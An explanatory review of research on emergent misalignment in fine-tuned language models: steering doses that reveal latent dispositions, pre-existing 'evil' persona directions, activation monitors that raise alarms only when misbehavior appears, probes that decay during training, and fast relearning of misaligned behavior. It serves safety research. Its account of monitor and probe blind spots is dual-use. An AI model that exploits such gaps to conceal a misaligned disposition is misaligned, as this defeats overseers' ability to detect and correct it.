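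Softmax can make a gradual change look abrupt even when researchers measure it after every step. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) trained small models to complete sentences with one word, such as "longing", instead of a close synonym, such as "yearning". The score for the preferred word sometimes jumped in a single step. Some jumps still occurred when the token embeddings were frozen, so reorganization of the embeddings did not cause those jumps. Prakash and Dontabhaktuni attribute the jumps to softmax acting on a smoothly growing difference in logits. In one model, the score jumped at higher learning rates but rose gradually at lower ones. Freezing the embeddings doesn't rule out a sudden change elsewhere in the network, though, because the other layers were still learning.

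### Capabilities that prompts can't yet reach

Ordinary prompts can also fail to reveal something a model has already learned. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained a small image generator on large red, large blue and small red circles, and asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. At first it drew something closer to one of the familiar types. But well before it responded correctly to the prompt, the researchers could make it draw small blue circles by directly changing its internal representations.

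Park and colleagues therefore divide learning into two stages, in which the model first acquires the ability and then learns to use it when asked. Their evidence comes mainly from simple artificial images and concerns an ability, not an inclination. But researchers could use the same method to detect a disposition that ordinary answers don't yet show, by steering every checkpoint and recording the smallest dose that produces the behavior.

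In the invented 40-step example, suppose each unit of steering adds 1 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer. Reaching an even chance of misalignment then takes 9 units of steering before training, 7 at step 8 and 5 at step 16, although the unsteered model still looks safe. If misalignment instead appeared suddenly at step 24, the required dose would stay at 9 until then. Measuring the dose throughout training could therefore distinguish gradual drift from a sudden change, but not erosion from growth, because either could steadily reduce the dose.

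In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) used a similar test to check whether editing a misaligned model's parameters had removed its disposition. The edited model became misaligned at the same steering dose as before, so the edit had apparently failed.

Nadaf also looked for the basis of misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read identical answers from a speaker described as either reckless or cautious, and Nadaf derived a small set of directions from the differences in its activations. Adding these directions to the untouched model at increasing strengths produced misaligned answers 0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4% of the time, and at least 98% of the responses were coherent. Adding a random vector of equal length produced no misaligned answers.

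Removing the same directions from the activations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero, while removing random ones left it at 27.5%. So the misalignment seems to have depended on directions that existed before the training. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice in its training data, which makes the result harder to interpret. The directions may represent bad characters in general, and a model that can't represent a bad adviser may be unable to learn bad advice.

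Nadaf's measurements of the first training step support the view that the shift toward misalignment starts early. A step on insecure code shifted probability toward misaligned answers on unrelated questions slightly more than a step on the same code with an educational purpose. The size of this first shift on each group of questions predicted later shifts up to step 375, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.80. However, relative to the size of the step, a first step on harmless chat had a stronger effect than one on insecure code. The correlations may therefore mostly reflect how easily the answers to each group of questions shift, rather than how harmful the training is.

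### Following internal directions through training

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted steering vectors for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" from pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished chat model. Harmful fine-tuning of such a model therefore doesn't have to build a representation of evil from scratch. But the vectors came from text in which the model portrayed an evil character on request, so they are not evidence that it is inclined to be evil unprompted.

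Tracking a direction during harmful fine-tuning could show whether the model drifts toward the trait before its behavior changes. The monitor built by Nghiem and colleagues rarely gave an early warning. In 16 of the 24 runs, the alarm came at the same checkpoint as the misbehavior. This is only limited evidence against early drift, because the researchers trained the monitor to estimate the current rate of misalignment and set the alarm at 6%, so an accurate monitor should raise it when the behavior crosses that rate. Comparing the raw internal readings at earlier checkpoints with those from a model trained on safe answers would be more informative. The comparison is needed because, in Llama and Gemma, even training on math problems moved the readings in the same direction as bad medical advice, though not as far.

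A fixed direction can also stop measuring the trait as the model changes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes matched to a model fell to near-chance accuracy within 1,500 further training steps. A 40-step run may be too short for this to matter, but in longer runs researchers need to refit the probe as training continues. Otherwise, a flat reading could mean either that the trait had not changed or that the probe no longer measured it.

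### Is reversal faster than first learning?

If harmful fine-tuning only covers up good behavior, a misaligned model should relearn good behavior faster than it first learned it. In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment, *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) found that models that learned a behavior and then lost it through other training relearned it faster than they had first learned it.

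In a simplified version of their theory, the probability S of an aligned answer changes at a rate proportional to

S × (1 − S) × (D − S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋).

Here D is the push from the training data, and C₊ and C₋ measure how concentrated the model's aligned and misaligned outputs are. Each is near 0 when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and 1 when it always chooses the same token. The terms with C₊ and C₋ pull the model away from whichever behavior currently dominates, and they pull harder when that behavior takes only a few forms. Earlier training can increase D by changing which words the model would use in an aligned answer, even if the model now rarely gives aligned answers.

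Fast relearning suggests that a latent trait remains, but it doesn't show where the trait came from. Suppose a model is trained to misbehave, then trained to be safe, and quickly relearns the misbehavior when the harmful training is repeated. The first round of harmful training may have created the trait that the second round brings back.

The factor S × (1 − S) also makes it easy to overestimate how fast a model relearns. It is about 48 times larger at a probability of 5% than at 0.1%, so a model with a small remnant of a behavior will seem to learn it much faster than a model without one, even if their log-odds rise at the same rate. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) addresses this problem in a study of forgotten facts. Models that had once learned the facts still started relearning ahead of the controls, and this head start was larger than the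 estimated gain in learning speed. The estimated gain stayed positive after a statistical adjustment for the head start, though the adjustment may have required extrapolating beyond the data.

The two sets of training data also need to match in everything except the behavior. Rao and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 safe examples and did not return in the final round. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again, and they concluded that the difference in length had caused most of the apparent rapid recovery.
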